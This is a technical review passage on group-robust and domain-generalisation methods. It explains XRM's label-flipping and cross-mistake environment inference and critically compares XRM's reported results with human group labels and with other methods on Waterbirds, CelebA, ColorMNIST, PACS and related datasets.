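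ProME trains without group labels, using environments that it infers from the network's features. It then freezes each saved checkpoint, fits a new last layer on group-balanced validation data, and ranks the resulting classifiers by worst-group validation accuracy. Wang and colleagues report an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. They took the competing methods' results from papers with different protocols, so the three-point lead does not measure how much the new ranking adds.

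### Spending the labels on training instead

ProME's second stage resembles DFR. Like Kirichenko and colleagues, Pezeshki and colleagues argue that a small group-labelled set is better used to retrain the last layer than to choose settings. The published figures support them. DFR averages 81.5% over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, while JTT averages 77.4% in its original paper, which used the labels only to choose settings.

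Bao and Barzilay make a similar case with a baseline they say the field had overlooked. Much like SSA, it trains an attribute predictor on the validation labels and runs GroupDRO on the predicted groups. The predictor's accuracy was 94.8% for backgrounds in Waterbirds, 97.7% for gender in CelebA and 99.9% for negation words in MultiNLI. Worst-group accuracy on the three datasets was 88.2%, 88.9% and 77.7%, on average 4.8 points higher than JTT's. The CelebA and MultiNLI results equal those they list for GroupDRO with a human label on every training example.

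This argument applies only to attributes that someone has labelled. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset with two spurious attributes and supplied labels for one of them. EVaLS, which used no group labels, had higher worst-group accuracy over both attributes than EVaLS-GL, which used the available labels to select its settings. DFR, which used those labels for training as well, did worst of the three.

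## How XRM infers environments

XRM infers environments for both the training set and the validation set, so nobody has to label the spurious attribute in either. Like JTT, it looks for the examples that a biased classifier gets wrong. But it trains two classifiers, tests each training example on the classifier that did not train on it, and changes labels during training so that both classifiers rely more and more on the spurious attribute. Pezeshki and colleagues released a first version in September 2023 and published a revised one at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. The core algorithm is the same in both:

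1. Toss a coin for each training example to put it in half A or half B.
2. Create two classifiers, A and B.
3. Update classifier A on half A and classifier B on half B, using a loss that gives every class equal weight.
4. For each training example, take the prediction of the classifier that does not train on it. Replace the example's current label with the predicted class, with a probability that rises with the classifier's confidence.
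5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until training converges.
6. Run steps 1 to 5 with several combinations of settings, and keep the combination that leaves the most labels changed.
7. Put an example in the second environment if either classifier gets its original label wrong. Put all other examples in the first environment.
8. Form one group for each combination of class label and environment, and train GroupDRO or another robust method on these groups.

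### Two halves and a balanced loss

For any training example, the held-in classifier is the one that trains on it, and the held-out classifier is the other one. On Waterbirds, each half of the training set contains about 2,400 images and about 28 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Because the split is random, one classifier could easily get 24 of these waterbirds and the other 32.

The loss in step 3 is

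sum over classes c of [ average of −log p_in(c) over the examples whose current label is c ]

where p_in(c) is the probability that the held-in classifier gives to class c. Averaging within each class first gives the classes equal weight. Waterbirds has 1,113 training images of waterbirds and 3,682 of landbirds, so each waterbird initially counts about 3.3 times as much as each landbird.

This balancing should reduce the bias towards the more common class. Because of that bias, more than half of JTT's error set on Waterbirds consisted of waterbirds on water.

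### Why the predictions come from the other classifier

When a classifier misclassifies an example it was not trained on, the mistake is evidence that the example does not fit the rule the classifier has learned, because the classifier cannot have memorised the example. Training errors cannot identify the minority if the classifier has memorised its training images, because it then makes no errors on them. Pezeshki and colleagues credit a similar construction to Feldman and Zhang (2020), whose paper *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* proposed the error on a held-out example as a measure of memorisation.

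AFR also uses held-out examples, but it sets aside a fifth of the training data to get them. In XRM, every training example has one classifier that did not train on it, so the method can assign every example to an environment. The disadvantage is that each classifier trains on only half of the data.

Pezeshki and colleagues found that XRM needs label flipping as well as held-out predictions, though they give no figures for XRM with either one removed. Ordinary training gets about 62% of the worst test group right, so they conclude that two ordinary classifiers would each recognise roughly half of the minority images. Those images would end up in the first environment with the majority. The split might still be useful, since JTT worked well with an error set that missed about half of the minority. But the ideal first-stage classifier gets every majority example right and every minority example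 wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. Label flipping moves both classifiers towards that ideal.

### The flip probability

Let p be the probability that the held-out classifier gives to its predicted class, and let n be the number of classes. The predicted class replaces the current label with probability

(p − 1/n) × n / (n − 1)

The flip probability rises linearly with p, from 0 when the classifier gives every class a probability of 1/n to 1 when it is certain (p = 1). With two classes, the formula simplifies to 2p − 1.

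| Classes | p | Calculation | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 × 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 × 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.45 × 2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.617 × 1.5 | 0.925 |

The rule applies to every training example but has no effect when the predicted class is already the current label. A flipped label can flip back if the held-out classifier later predicts the original class.

Because XRM applies the rule repeatedly, the formula mainly affects how soon a label flips. If the held-out classifier keeps predicting the same wrong class with p = 0.75, the original label has only about a 0.1% chance of lasting ten iterations. Even at p = 0.525, where the flip probability is 0.05, the label has about a 0.6% chance of lasting a hundred iterations. If the predictions stabilize, nearly every label will eventually match the held-out prediction.

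Flips must be rare at the start of training, when mistakes are random. If an untrained network happened to predict the wrong class with probability 0.75 for some examples, it would immediately flip half of their labels, for reasons unrelated to the spurious attribute. In the 2023 version, Pezeshki and colleagues calibrated the networks before training by rescaling their outputs. In the 2024 version, they instead set the last layer to zero, so that every class starts with the same probability.

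The XRM paper does not prove that the process ends with both classifiers relying on the spurious attribute. Standard theory does not cover this process, because the labels change as the classifiers learn. The paper predicts that calibration will matter in any future theory, since an overconfident classifier flips labels sooner.

### A majority image and a minority image

The table shows invented probabilities for two Waterbirds images over five iterations. Both images are in half A, so classifier A trains on them and classifier B makes the held-out predictions. Real training would normally take many more iterations to reach this level of confidence.

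| Iteration | Waterbird on water: B's probability for "waterbird" | Waterbird on land: B's probability for "landbird" | Flip probability for the image on land | Chance that its label is still "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.8% |

Classifier B has started to learn the background, so its prediction for the image on water agrees with the label. Its growing confidence has no effect on that label. For the image on land, relying on the background causes B to make a mistake, and the label will probably flip within a few iterations.

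Suppose the label flips in the third iteration, and classifier A also gives "landbird" a probability of 0.75 for this image. Before the flip, training on the image raised A's waterbird output with a gradient of size 0.75, which is 1 minus the probability of the current label. This weakened the link between land and landbirds and strengthened the link between the bird's shape and waterbirds. After the flip, training raises the landbird output instead, with a gradient of size 0.25. This strengthens A's reliance on the background and weakens its use of shape.

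This change makes classifier A more confident that the waterbirds on land in half B are landbirds, so their labels flip sooner. Classifier B then trains on those flipped labels and becomes more confident in its mistakes on half A. Pezeshki and colleagues call this feedback an echo chamber.

The next table shows how well each feature predicts the labels before and after flipping, if only minority labels flip. It assumes that bird shape perfectly predicts the original label.

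| Minority labels flipped | Labels that match the background | Labels that match the bird's shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 240 | 95.0% | 100% |
| 60 of 240 | 96.2% | 98.7% |
| 120 of 240 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 240 of 240 | 100% | 95.0% |

At first, a classifier can fit every label by learning shape, while the background predicts the wrong label for the 240 minority images. Once XRM has flipped all 240 of those labels, the reverse is true, so a classifier can fit every label from the background without learning shape or memorising the minority images.

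The feedback depends on the classifiers learning the background first. If both learned shape first, most held-out predictions would be correct, so few labels would flip, and many of those would flip back. XRM therefore assumes, like JTT and EIIL, that a network learns the spurious feature first.

On Waterbirds, Pezeshki and colleagues found that almost all the flips happened in the two smallest groups and that the number of flipped labels levelled off as training continued. They also tested which features the classifiers used, on images that join a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture of a coat or dress. The digit matched the label in 99% of the training images. They compared each classifier's outputs before and after replacing the digit with an average image. Without the digit, an ERM classifier's outputs still varied somewhat, so it had partly learned to recognise the clothing. An XRM classifier's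 outputs hardly varied, so it relied almost entirely on the digit, as the first stage requires.

### Choosing the settings by counting flips

Different learning rates and other settings produce different pairs of classifiers. Pezeshki and colleagues choose the pair with the largest share of flipped labels at the end of training. They compare each final label with the original, so a label counts at most once however often it flipped, and doesn't count if it ended at its original value. This selection method requires no group labels.

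Each flipped label marks an example that the held-out classifier got wrong with some confidence. Few labels flip if the classifiers barely learn anything, because their confidence stays low, or if they learn the bird's shape well, because most held-out predictions are correct. The share of flipped labels should therefore be largest when the classifiers have learned the background and little else. But difficult images and mislabelled examples can also cause flips, so a large share does not prove that the classifiers rely on a spurious attribute.

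The criterion can also favour a useless classifier. If both classifiers predict "landbird" for every Waterbirds image, they flip the labels of all 1,113 waterbirds, or 23% of the training set. Classifiers that followed the background perfectly would flip only 240 labels, or 5%. Pezeshki and colleagues therefore discard any combination of settings that misclassifies every example in one class, and they say such combinations are rare.

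This exclusion would miss classifiers that still get a few waterbirds right, but the balanced loss makes such classifiers less likely. If only ten training images still had the label "waterbird", those ten would together count as much in the loss as the other 4,785. Balancing does not help if no images keep a class's label, because the loss then has no term for that class.

The evidence that counting flips works comes from Waterbirds, where settings that flipped a larger share of labels tended to give higher worst-group accuracy after the second stage. In a more detailed test, Pezeshki and colleagues varied XRM's learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) over a grid. For each combination, they trained XRM to the end and then ran GroupDRO with fixed settings on the inferred groups, so any difference in accuracy came from the first stage.

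The combination with the most flips gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%. Many other combinations, some with very different settings, came close to the best result. However, the grid used batches of 512 images, while the main image experiments drew batch sizes between 32 and 128. Similar tests on MultiNLI or CivilComments would be more informative, because the spurious attribute is much less correlated with the label in those datasets.

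Unlike JTT, XRM doesn't require choosing when to stop the first stage of training. On Waterbirds, Pezeshki and colleagues show that the worst-group accuracy of an earlier type of two-stage method peaked at 79% when the first stage stopped at the right moment, and fell to 68% when training continued. With XRM, accuracy reached 87% and stayed there because, with the labels flipped, the classifiers gained little from learning the minority images later on.

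### The cross-mistake rule

After choosing a pair of classifiers, XRM assigns each example x with label y to an environment:

e(x, y) = 1 if classifier A's prediction for x differs from y, or classifier B's does; otherwise 0

An example with a value of 1 goes to the second environment. A mistake by either classifier is enough, so the rule doesn't need to check which half an example came from to count a mistake by the classifier that didn't train on it. If classifier A has memorised a waterbird on land in half A but classifier B classifies it as a landbird, the image goes to the second environment. The same rule works on the validation set, because neither classifier trained on it.

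Because one classifier's mistake is enough to put an image in the second environment, more majority images end up there when the two classifiers make different mistakes. Suppose each misclassifies 2% of the 4,555 majority images. The second environment then receives 91 majority images if the classifiers misclassify the same ones, or about 180 if their mistakes are independent, compared with at most 240 minority images. The echo chamber reduces this problem by bringing the two classifiers' predictions closer together, and on Waterbirds their outputs were almost identical. XRM differs in this respect from methods that train several networks to disagree.

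The label y in the rule must be the original one, but the code that Pezeshki and colleagues print in the paper overwrites the training labels each time it flips them, then passes the overwritten labels to the cross-mistake rule. The 2023 listing does the same. The table shows the effect if both classifiers follow the background perfectly.

| Training images | Original label | Final label and both predictions | Environment from the original label | Environment from the final label |
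|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | Landbird | Landbird | First | First |
| Waterbirds on water | Waterbird | Waterbird | First | First |
| Landbirds on water | Landbird | Waterbird | Second | First |
| Waterbirds on land | Waterbird | Landbird | Second | First |

With the final labels, neither classifier appears to make any mistakes, so every training image goes to the first environment. GroupDRO would then have only the two classes to balance. The validation images would still have correct environments, because the code never changes their labels.

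The experiments almost certainly used the original labels. The selection rule compares final labels with original ones, so the code behind the experiments must have kept a copy of the originals. In the Waterbirds results, the two smallest groups also appear in the second environment, which would not happen with the flipped labels. Code adapted from the printed version needs to save the original labels before training and use them in the last step.

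### From environments to groups

XRM always infers two environments, however many values the spurious attribute has. Combining them with the class labels gives two groups per class, so Waterbirds has four inferred groups and MultiNLI has six. On Waterbirds, a perfect split would put the 56 waterbirds on land and the 184 landbirds on water in the second environment, recovering the four human-annotated groups exactly.

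Pezeshki and colleagues plot how confidently the classifiers get each image right or wrong. If we correct the paper's swapped names, no waterbirds on water appear among the mistakes. The inferred group that should contain the waterbirds on land therefore contains none of these majority-group birds, whereas JTT's error set contains some.

The second stage trains a model with GroupDRO on the inferred groups in the training set. It chooses the settings and stopping time by the worst accuracy across the inferred groups in the validation set. Only the final evaluation uses human group labels, to measure worst-group accuracy on the test set.

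### Networks, settings and running time

For images, the 2024 version of XRM uses a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on other photographs, and each classifier is a linear layer on the network's features. For text, it uses BERT, a pretrained language network. For the small ColorMNIST images, it uses a simple three-layer network.

A linear layer trained on frozen features can still memorise a small training set. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image, enough for a linear layer to fit almost any labelling of the 2,400 images in half of Waterbirds, so held-out predictions are still useful on that dataset. The layer could not fit arbitrary labels for the roughly 81,000 images in half of CelebA.

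In 2023, Pezeshki and colleagues recommended using the same kind of network for XRM's two classifiers and the second stage, so that the environments would reflect the shortcuts available to the final classifier. The 2024 version drops this recommendation. If XRM's classifiers are linear layers on frozen features but the second stage trains the whole ResNet-50, the second stage could learn a shortcut that the linear layers cannot use, and XRM might not reveal it.

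The two versions also choose settings differently:

| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations of settings | 16 | 10 |
| Runs per combination | 10 | 1 |
| Extra runs with the chosen settings | None | 10 |
| Learning rates for images | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.00001 to 0.001 |
| Inferred environments | One set, from outputs averaged over ten runs | Ten sets, one from each run |

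Averaging the outputs probably makes the environments more reliable, but the standard deviations in the 2023 version don't include the variation between first-stage runs. Results from a single run of XRM could therefore vary more than those figures suggest.

One run of XRM takes about as long as one run of ordinary training. On Waterbirds, Pezeshki and colleagues measured about ten minutes for XRM and 20 hours for learning to split on the same type of graphics processor. Choosing XRM's settings requires multiple runs. At ten minutes each, the 20 first-stage runs in the 2024 version would take about 3 hours and 20 minutes, and the 160 in the 2023 version about 27 hours. Learning to split would also take longer if its settings needed tuning.

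## XRM's results against human group labels, and its failures

The most direct test of XRM's groups is to train the same second-stage method on them and on human-labeled groups. Pezeshki and colleagues did this with seven datasets. Besides the five recurring ones, they used MetaShift, a set of 3,499 photographs of cats and dogs in different surroundings, and ImageNetBG, a nine-class image dataset for measuring reliance on backgrounds.

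For each method and dataset, they tried ten random combinations of settings, kept the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy, and ran it ten more times. When no groups were available, they used the classes instead. The table gives GroupDRO's worst-group test accuracy in per cent, always measured on the human-labelled groups, with the standard deviation over those ten runs.

| Dataset | Class labels only | Human groups | XRM groups |
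|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 86.5 ± 0.5 | 88.1 ± 0.9 |
| CelebA | 68.4 ± 2.1 | 88.3 ± 2.1 | 89.1 ± 1.3 |
| MultiNLI | 68.6 ± 1.4 | 73.4 ± 4.8 | 72.1 ± 1.0 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 ± 1.1 | 73.8 ± 0.6 | 72.2 ± 0.8 |
| ColorMNIST | 9.9 ± 0.0 | 10.1 ± 0.2 | 69.7 ± 1.1 |
| MetaShift | 72.5 ± 3.0 | 80.3 ± 0.9 | 77.5 ± 1.0 |
| ImageNetBG | 78.3 ± 0.9 | 78.2 ± 0.9 | 78.2 ± 1.2 |
| Average | 61.6 | 70.1 | 78.1 |
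| Average without ColorMNIST | 70.3 | 80.1 | 79.5 |

XRM's eight-point lead over human groups in the overall average comes entirely from ColorMNIST. On the other six datasets, human groups score about half a point higher. XRM's groups still give 94% of the improvement over class labels that human groups give, which is a strong result for a method that uses no group labels.

XRM beats human group labels by 1.6 points on Waterbirds, but trails them by 1.6 points on CivilComments and 2.8 on MetaShift. With ten runs each, chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain these differences. The differences on CelebA and MultiNLI are small enough that they could be due to chance. On ImageNetBG, no kind of group makes any difference, so the results there provide little evidence about XRM.

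The standard deviations leave out luck in the search for the second stage's settings, because the XRM experiments repeat only the final training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), whose co-author Lopez-Paz also helped design XRM, warns that one method can beat another simply because its random search happened on better settings. It therefore repeats its whole study three times, including the search.

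XRM's lead on Waterbirds also disappears against the higher scores that other papers report for GroupDRO with known groups. Wang and colleagues compare XRM with such scores, and the averages over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments are 83.1% with XRM's groups and 83.4% with human ones.

The two text datasets are weak tests of inferred training groups, because choosing ERM's settings well is nearly enough to match GroupDRO. When human validation groups determine its settings, ERM reaches 72.0% on MultiNLI and 74.0% on CivilComments, about as high as GroupDRO with either human or XRM groups. On MultiNLI, GroupDRO also has lower average accuracy with XRM's groups (75.8%) than with human groups (80.6%).

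### Why the human environments fail on ColorMNIST

ColorMNIST's human labels record which of two training environments a digit came from, not its colour. The validation data have the same two environments.

The table compares a classifier that uses only colour with one that uses only shape. The XRM rows assume a perfect split between digits whose colour agrees with the label and those whose colour does not.

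| Data | Accuracy using colour | Accuracy using shape |
|---|---|---|
| Human environment 1 | 80% | 75% |
| Human environment 2 | 90% | 75% |
| XRM environment 1 | 100% | 75% |
| XRM environment 2 | 0% | 75% |
| Test data | 10% | 75% |

With the human environments, a colour classifier is more accurate than a shape classifier even in its worse environment, so GroupDRO and choosing settings by worst-environment validation accuracy both favour colour. With XRM's environments, the colour classifier's worst-environment accuracy falls to zero, and the shape classifier does better. XRM's 69.7% accuracy is close to the 75% that a perfect shape classifier would reach.

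This is a success for XRM, but it does not show that inferred groups work better than knowing the spurious attribute. If a person had recorded each digit's colour, combining colour with the label would have given the same four groups as a perfect XRM split. Wang and colleagues used label-and-colour groups on a similar dataset, and DFR reached 70.9% on the worst group.

The two original environments contain useful information for IRM, but using it is hard without test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used each environment in turn as the test set and averaged the accuracies. When they chose settings using validation data from the training environments, IRM averaged 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. When they used data from the test environment instead, IRM rose to 70.2% and ERM to only 58.5%.

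### The choice of second stage

XRM's groups do less well with the simpler balancing methods, reweighting (RWG) and subsampling (SUBG). The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for both methods in the same set of experiments.

| Dataset | RWG, human groups | RWG, XRM groups | SUBG, human groups | SUBG, XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.3 | 82.0 | 87.1 | 77.7 |
| CelebA | 82.6 | 81.1 | 83.9 | 81.1 |
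| MultiNLI | 71.3 | 70.2 | 52.4 | 72.0 |
| CivilComments | 73.4 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| ColorMNIST | 10.3 | 69.4 | 9.9 | 65.2 |
| MetaShift | 76.3 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 77.6 |
| ImageNetBG | 79.0 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| Average without ColorMNIST | 78.3 | 76.4 | 75.1 | 71.7 |

With RWG, human group labels give better results than XRM's groups on every dataset except ColorMNIST. With SUBG, XRM's groups give only 44.6% on CivilComments, about 21 points below subsampling by class alone (65.4%). Unequal treatment of the groups can't be the whole cause, because RWG balances the same groups and scores 72.2%. The main difference is that SUBG discards data. The smallest inferred group may consist largely of ambiguous or mislabelled comments, and after subsampling it makes up a quarter of the remaining data. This is only a likely explanation, because Pezeshki and colleagues do not give the sizes of the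 inferred groups.

The reverse result on MultiNLI is less informative. SUBG with human groups averaged 52.4% with a standard deviation of 25.8 points, so a few failed runs probably pulled the average down. Idrissi and colleagues got 68.9% with the same method and human groups.

On Waterbirds, XRM's groups must differ somewhat from the four human groups, because otherwise each second-stage method would have scored about the same with both. GroupDRO scores about the same or slightly better with XRM's groups, but RWG loses 5.3 points and SUBG loses 9.4. GroupDRO seems to tolerate the differences better, perhaps because it adjusts the group weights during training.

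Retraining the last layer with human group labels can make the partition matter much less. Wang and colleagues compared four versions of their first stage on Waterbirds, changing the network that supplied the partition, the rule for making it, or the penalty that used it. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2%. After they retrained the last layer on group-balanced validation data, all four versions scored between 90.3% and 91.6%. On CivilComments, retraining reduced the spread from 10.0 points to 0.3. Better inferred groups would therefore add little on these datasets for a developer who has human group labels, but XRM is meant for use without such labels.

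### Other methods without group labels

Pezeshki and colleagues call JTT the second-best method without group labels, with an average worst-group accuracy of 58.9% over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. But their table lists higher averages for both ERM (63.9%) and BAM (79.8%). XRM averages 80.4%. They also say that AFR, the best method with human validation groups, "lags far" behind XRM, but its average is 78.6%, 1.8 points lower.

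The next table gives the worst-group accuracies they list, in per cent. All except XRM's come from earlier papers.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average of the first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 64.5 | 41.7 | 64.7 | – | 57.0 |
| Learning to split | 86.1 | 83.3 | 72.1 | – | 80.5 |
| BAM | 89.1 | 80.1 | 70.8 | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| XRM with GroupDRO | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 72.2 | 83.1 |

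XRM leads BAM by about three points if we exclude CivilComments, where JTT also did unusually well in the BAM experiments. Nearly all of this lead comes from CelebA, and it may not hold with other networks. When Zhao and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CelebA using GroupDRO with XRM's groups, it scored 84.6%.

So XRM is probably the best of these methods on the published figures, but its lead is a few points rather than the 21 that the comparison with JTT suggests.

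### Joined images and CIFAR-10

The images that join a handwritten digit to a harder picture give a cleaner test because the digit is spurious by construction. The digit matches the label in only 50% of the validation and test images, while the harder picture always matches it.

With coats and dresses as the harder half, worst-group accuracy was 50.7% for ERM, 86.7% for GroupDRO with XRM's groups and 85.3% for GroupDRO with the true groups. With cars and trucks, the figures were 48.3%, 68.8% and 69.4%. The true groups did only 0.6 points better than XRM's on cars and trucks, so the remaining errors there come mostly from the difficulty of learning the pictures, not from group inference.

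On the coat-and-dress images, XRM's own classifiers relied almost entirely on the digit. Replacing the digit with an average image hardly changed the outputs of the GroupDRO classifier trained on XRM's groups, so that classifier had learned to use the clothing instead, as intended.

Pezeshki and colleagues also ran XRM on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs with no group labels. In the plane and deer classes, the images that the held-out classifier got right mostly showed planes in blue skies and deer in green landscapes. The misclassified images were less typical. This suggests that XRM found a background shortcut, but the only evidence is sample images, and an unusual pose or a badly cropped animal could cause the same mistakes.

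### Domain generalisation with CORAL

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare domain generalisation methods under equal conditions. It holds out each environment in turn, trains on the rest and averages the test accuracies. They trained 45,900 networks and found that none of eight specialised methods beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average, however they chose the hyperparameters.

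Pezeshki and colleagues used CORAL as the second stage here. CORAL trains the classifier while encouraging the network's features to have the same mean and covariance in every environment. Its penalty for two environments is, up to constant factors,

‖mean₁ − mean₂‖² + ‖Cov₁ − Cov₂‖²

For example, if a feature that responds to hard outlines averages 0.9 on sketches and 0.4 on photographs, it adds 0.25 to the first term. Training can reduce this penalty by making the feature less sensitive to style.

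The table gives average test accuracy and accuracy on the worst held-out environment, both in per cent. The last column gives ERM's results from the original DomainBed study.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL, human environments | CORAL, XRM environments | ERM, original study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.97 / 64.85 | 77.87 / 65.00 | 77.66 / 66.15 | 77.4 / 63.3 |
| PACS | 83.35 / 72.55 | 84.99 / 77.70 | 83.81 / 77.30 | 85.7 / 78.0 |
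| Office-Home | 65.47 / 52.25 | 67.74 / 53.55 | 67.01 / 53.90 | 67.5 / 53.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.02 / 34.60 | 48.51 / 37.15 | 49.60 / 38.00 | 47.2 / – |
| DomainNet | 31.69 / 9.30 | 41.97 / 13.25 | 35.87 / 11.60 | 41.2 / – |
| Average | 61.10 / 46.71 | 64.22 / 49.33 | 62.79 / 49.39 | 63.8 / – |

Pezeshki and colleagues conclude that XRM's environments perform about as well as human-labeled ones. This holds for worst-environment accuracy, and for average accuracy on the first four datasets. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles, average accuracy is 6.1 points lower with XRM's environments.

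The improvement over ERM is less certain. ERM's 31.69% on DomainNet is almost ten points below the 41.2% in the original study, although CORAL with human environments matches the original 41.8%. On PACS, the original ERM reached 78.0% on its worst environment, higher than CORAL with either set of environments. Compared with the original ERM results, CORAL with XRM's environments has the same average on the first four datasets (69.5%) and is 5.3 points lower on DomainNet.

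Batch sizes may explain part of the DomainNet gap. DomainBed's code draws a separate batch from every training environment at each step, so a run on five human environments processes more images per step than a run on XRM's two. Pezeshki and colleagues trained ERM on one pooled set, so that run processes the fewest. The three accuracies follow the same order. Dividing DomainNet into random environments would test this explanation. Two environments may also be too few to capture the differences among five training styles.

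### Inferred environments that do not match human ones

Pezeshki and colleagues ran a control on PACS in which CORAL used random environments. It scored 71.60% on its worst held-out style, compared with 72.55% for ERM and 77.30% for CORAL with XRM's environments. Splitting the data is therefore not enough by itself, and XRM's split must contain useful information.

XRM's environments nevertheless differ from the human-labelled ones, which are the styles. The next table shows the percentage of each style that XRM put in its first environment in the run that held out photographs. It also gives the normalised mutual information between XRM's environments and the styles, which is 0 when the two are unrelated.

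| Class | Art | Cartoons | Sketches | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 96.6 | 42.0 | 0.0 | 0.37 |
| Guitar | 0.0 | 0.7 | 64.8 | 0.32 |
| Horse | 0.0 | 0.6 | 42.4 | 0.20 |
| Elephant | 0.8 | 23.6 | 58.9 | 0.16 |
| Giraffe | 4.6 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 0.13 |
| Person | 5.1 | 45.7 | 20.0 | 0.13 |
| Dog | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The first environment contains nearly all the painted houses and most of the sketched guitars, so it doesn't correspond to any one style. Pezeshki and colleagues say that XRM sorts images by difficulty, and that a mismatch between environments and styles is harmless as long as the second stage can learn from the environments.

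Pezeshki and colleagues describe the dogs as a class with no alignment, but XRM put every dog in the second environment, so it didn't split the class. If the numbering follows the cross-mistake rule, at least one of the two classifiers got each dog wrong. Pezeshki and colleagues say they exclude this degenerate outcome when choosing settings, though it could have appeared later, when they repeated XRM with new random seeds. An environment without dogs also creates a problem for CORAL, which will penalise features that recognise dogs because their averages differ between the two environments.

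Most of the benefit on PACS comes from one style. When sketches were the test environment, accuracy rose from 72.55% with ERM to 79.15% with CORAL and XRM's environments. The same change lowered accuracy by 2.75 points on art and 3.35 on cartoons, and raised it by 1.35 on photographs. The table above therefore describes a split from a run with a small gain, and the split behind the large gain on sketches may look different.

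### Four versions of the coloured digits

XRM relies on the assumption that the feature a network learns fastest is the spurious one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on four versions of the coloured digits, which cover every combination of which feature, shape or colour, is core and which is the better predictor. In the test data, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The table gives average test accuracy as a proportion.

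| Version | Core feature | Shape agrees with label in training | Colour agrees with label in training | ERM | XRM with GroupDRO | Core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | Shape | 75% | 85% | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Inverse ColorMNIST | Shape | 85% | 75% | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Inverse MCOLOR | Colour | 85% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| MCOLOR | Colour | 75% | 85% | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

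When shape is the core feature, XRM comes close to the best possible accuracy and clearly beats ERM. It does so even in Inverse ColorMNIST, where shape predicts the training labels better than colour does. How quickly a feature is learned seems to affect XRM's performance more than how well it predicts the labels, at least at these rates.

XRM does worse than ERM when colour is the core feature. ERM already learns to use colour, and is as accurate as a classifier that uses only colour. XRM's first stage also learns colour, so training on the groups it infers pushes the final classifier towards shape, as happens with EIIL on MCOLOR.

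ColorMNIST and MCOLOR have the same pooled training data, as do the two inverse versions, so a developer who has only that data cannot know whether XRM will help. Pezeshki and colleagues accept this limit and recommend XRM for problems where the developer wants the classifier to ignore whatever it learns fastest.

The sizes of the effects are harder to trust than their direction. Training on the same pooled data should produce similar classifiers, so the two test scores in each pair should be linked. Let s be how often a classifier follows shape when shape and colour point to different classes, and assume it gives the shared answer when they agree. Its expected accuracy is then

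on ColorMNIST: 0.10 + 0.65s

on MCOLOR: 0.85 − 0.75s

Lin and colleagues' results fit these formulas well. EIIL scored 67.2% on ColorMNIST, which gives s = 0.88 and a predicted score of 19% on MCOLOR. It scored 17.8%. ERM scored 14.5% on ColorMNIST, which gives a predicted score of 80% on MCOLOR, and it scored 80.1%.

XRM's results do not match the predictions. Its 0.71 on ColorMNIST implies 0.15 on MCOLOR, but the reported result is 0.57. ERM's 0.37 implies 0.54, but the reported result is 0.85. In the inverse pair, XRM's 0.82 implies 0.13, but the reported result is 0.40. Something other than the core feature must therefore have differed within each pair, perhaps the settings or the length of training. ERM's 0.37 is also hard to reconcile with the main comparison, where ERM scored 10.0% on the worst group of ColorMNIST, as a classifier using only colour would. If XRM's success on ColorMNIST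 is typical, its failure on MCOLOR should be more severe than the table suggests.

### Learning environments by transforming the data

Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, take another approach, called UAED. It creates new environments by changing the examples, whereas XRM sorts existing examples into environments:

1. Choose a family of transformations with an adjustable value γ, such as the angle of a rotation or the strength of the link between colour and label.
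2. Start with a probability distribution over γ, called the policy. Each value of γ defines an environment.
3. Sample several values from the policy and train the classifier on the transformed data with a robust method such as IRM, CORAL or GroupDRO.
4. Update the policy as well, and keep alternating between the two updates.

Training minimises

average loss under the policy + η × robustness penalty + β × KL(policy ‖ prior)

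The last term keeps the policy close to a fixed starting distribution, and the constants η and β weight the two penalties. The GroupDRO version replaces the first two terms with a smooth approximation to the worst environment's loss.

Matymov and colleagues say that this version finds difficult environments, but the stated objective minimises the loss over both the classifier and the policy, which favours easier environments unless the prior prevents it. AGRO instead trains its group predictor to raise the classifier's loss.

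On ColorMNIST, adaptive IRM reached 72.3% on the reversed test data, compared with 66.8% for IRM with the original environments and 72.2% for IRM with two better-chosen environments, where colour disagreed with the label 20% and 80% of the time. Under the learned policy, colour disagreed with the label about 35% of the time on average. Colour therefore matched the label for about 65% of the digits, which made it a worse predictor than shape, at 75%. This alone could explain much of the improvement.

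Adaptive IRM's larger gain on rotated digits is similarly easy to explain, because its classifier had seen the test angles during training. IRM trained on digits at 0° and 90° scored 65.8% on its worst test angle, and adaptive IRM scored 94.2%. The adaptive policy gave almost equal weight to all the available rotations, including those in the test.

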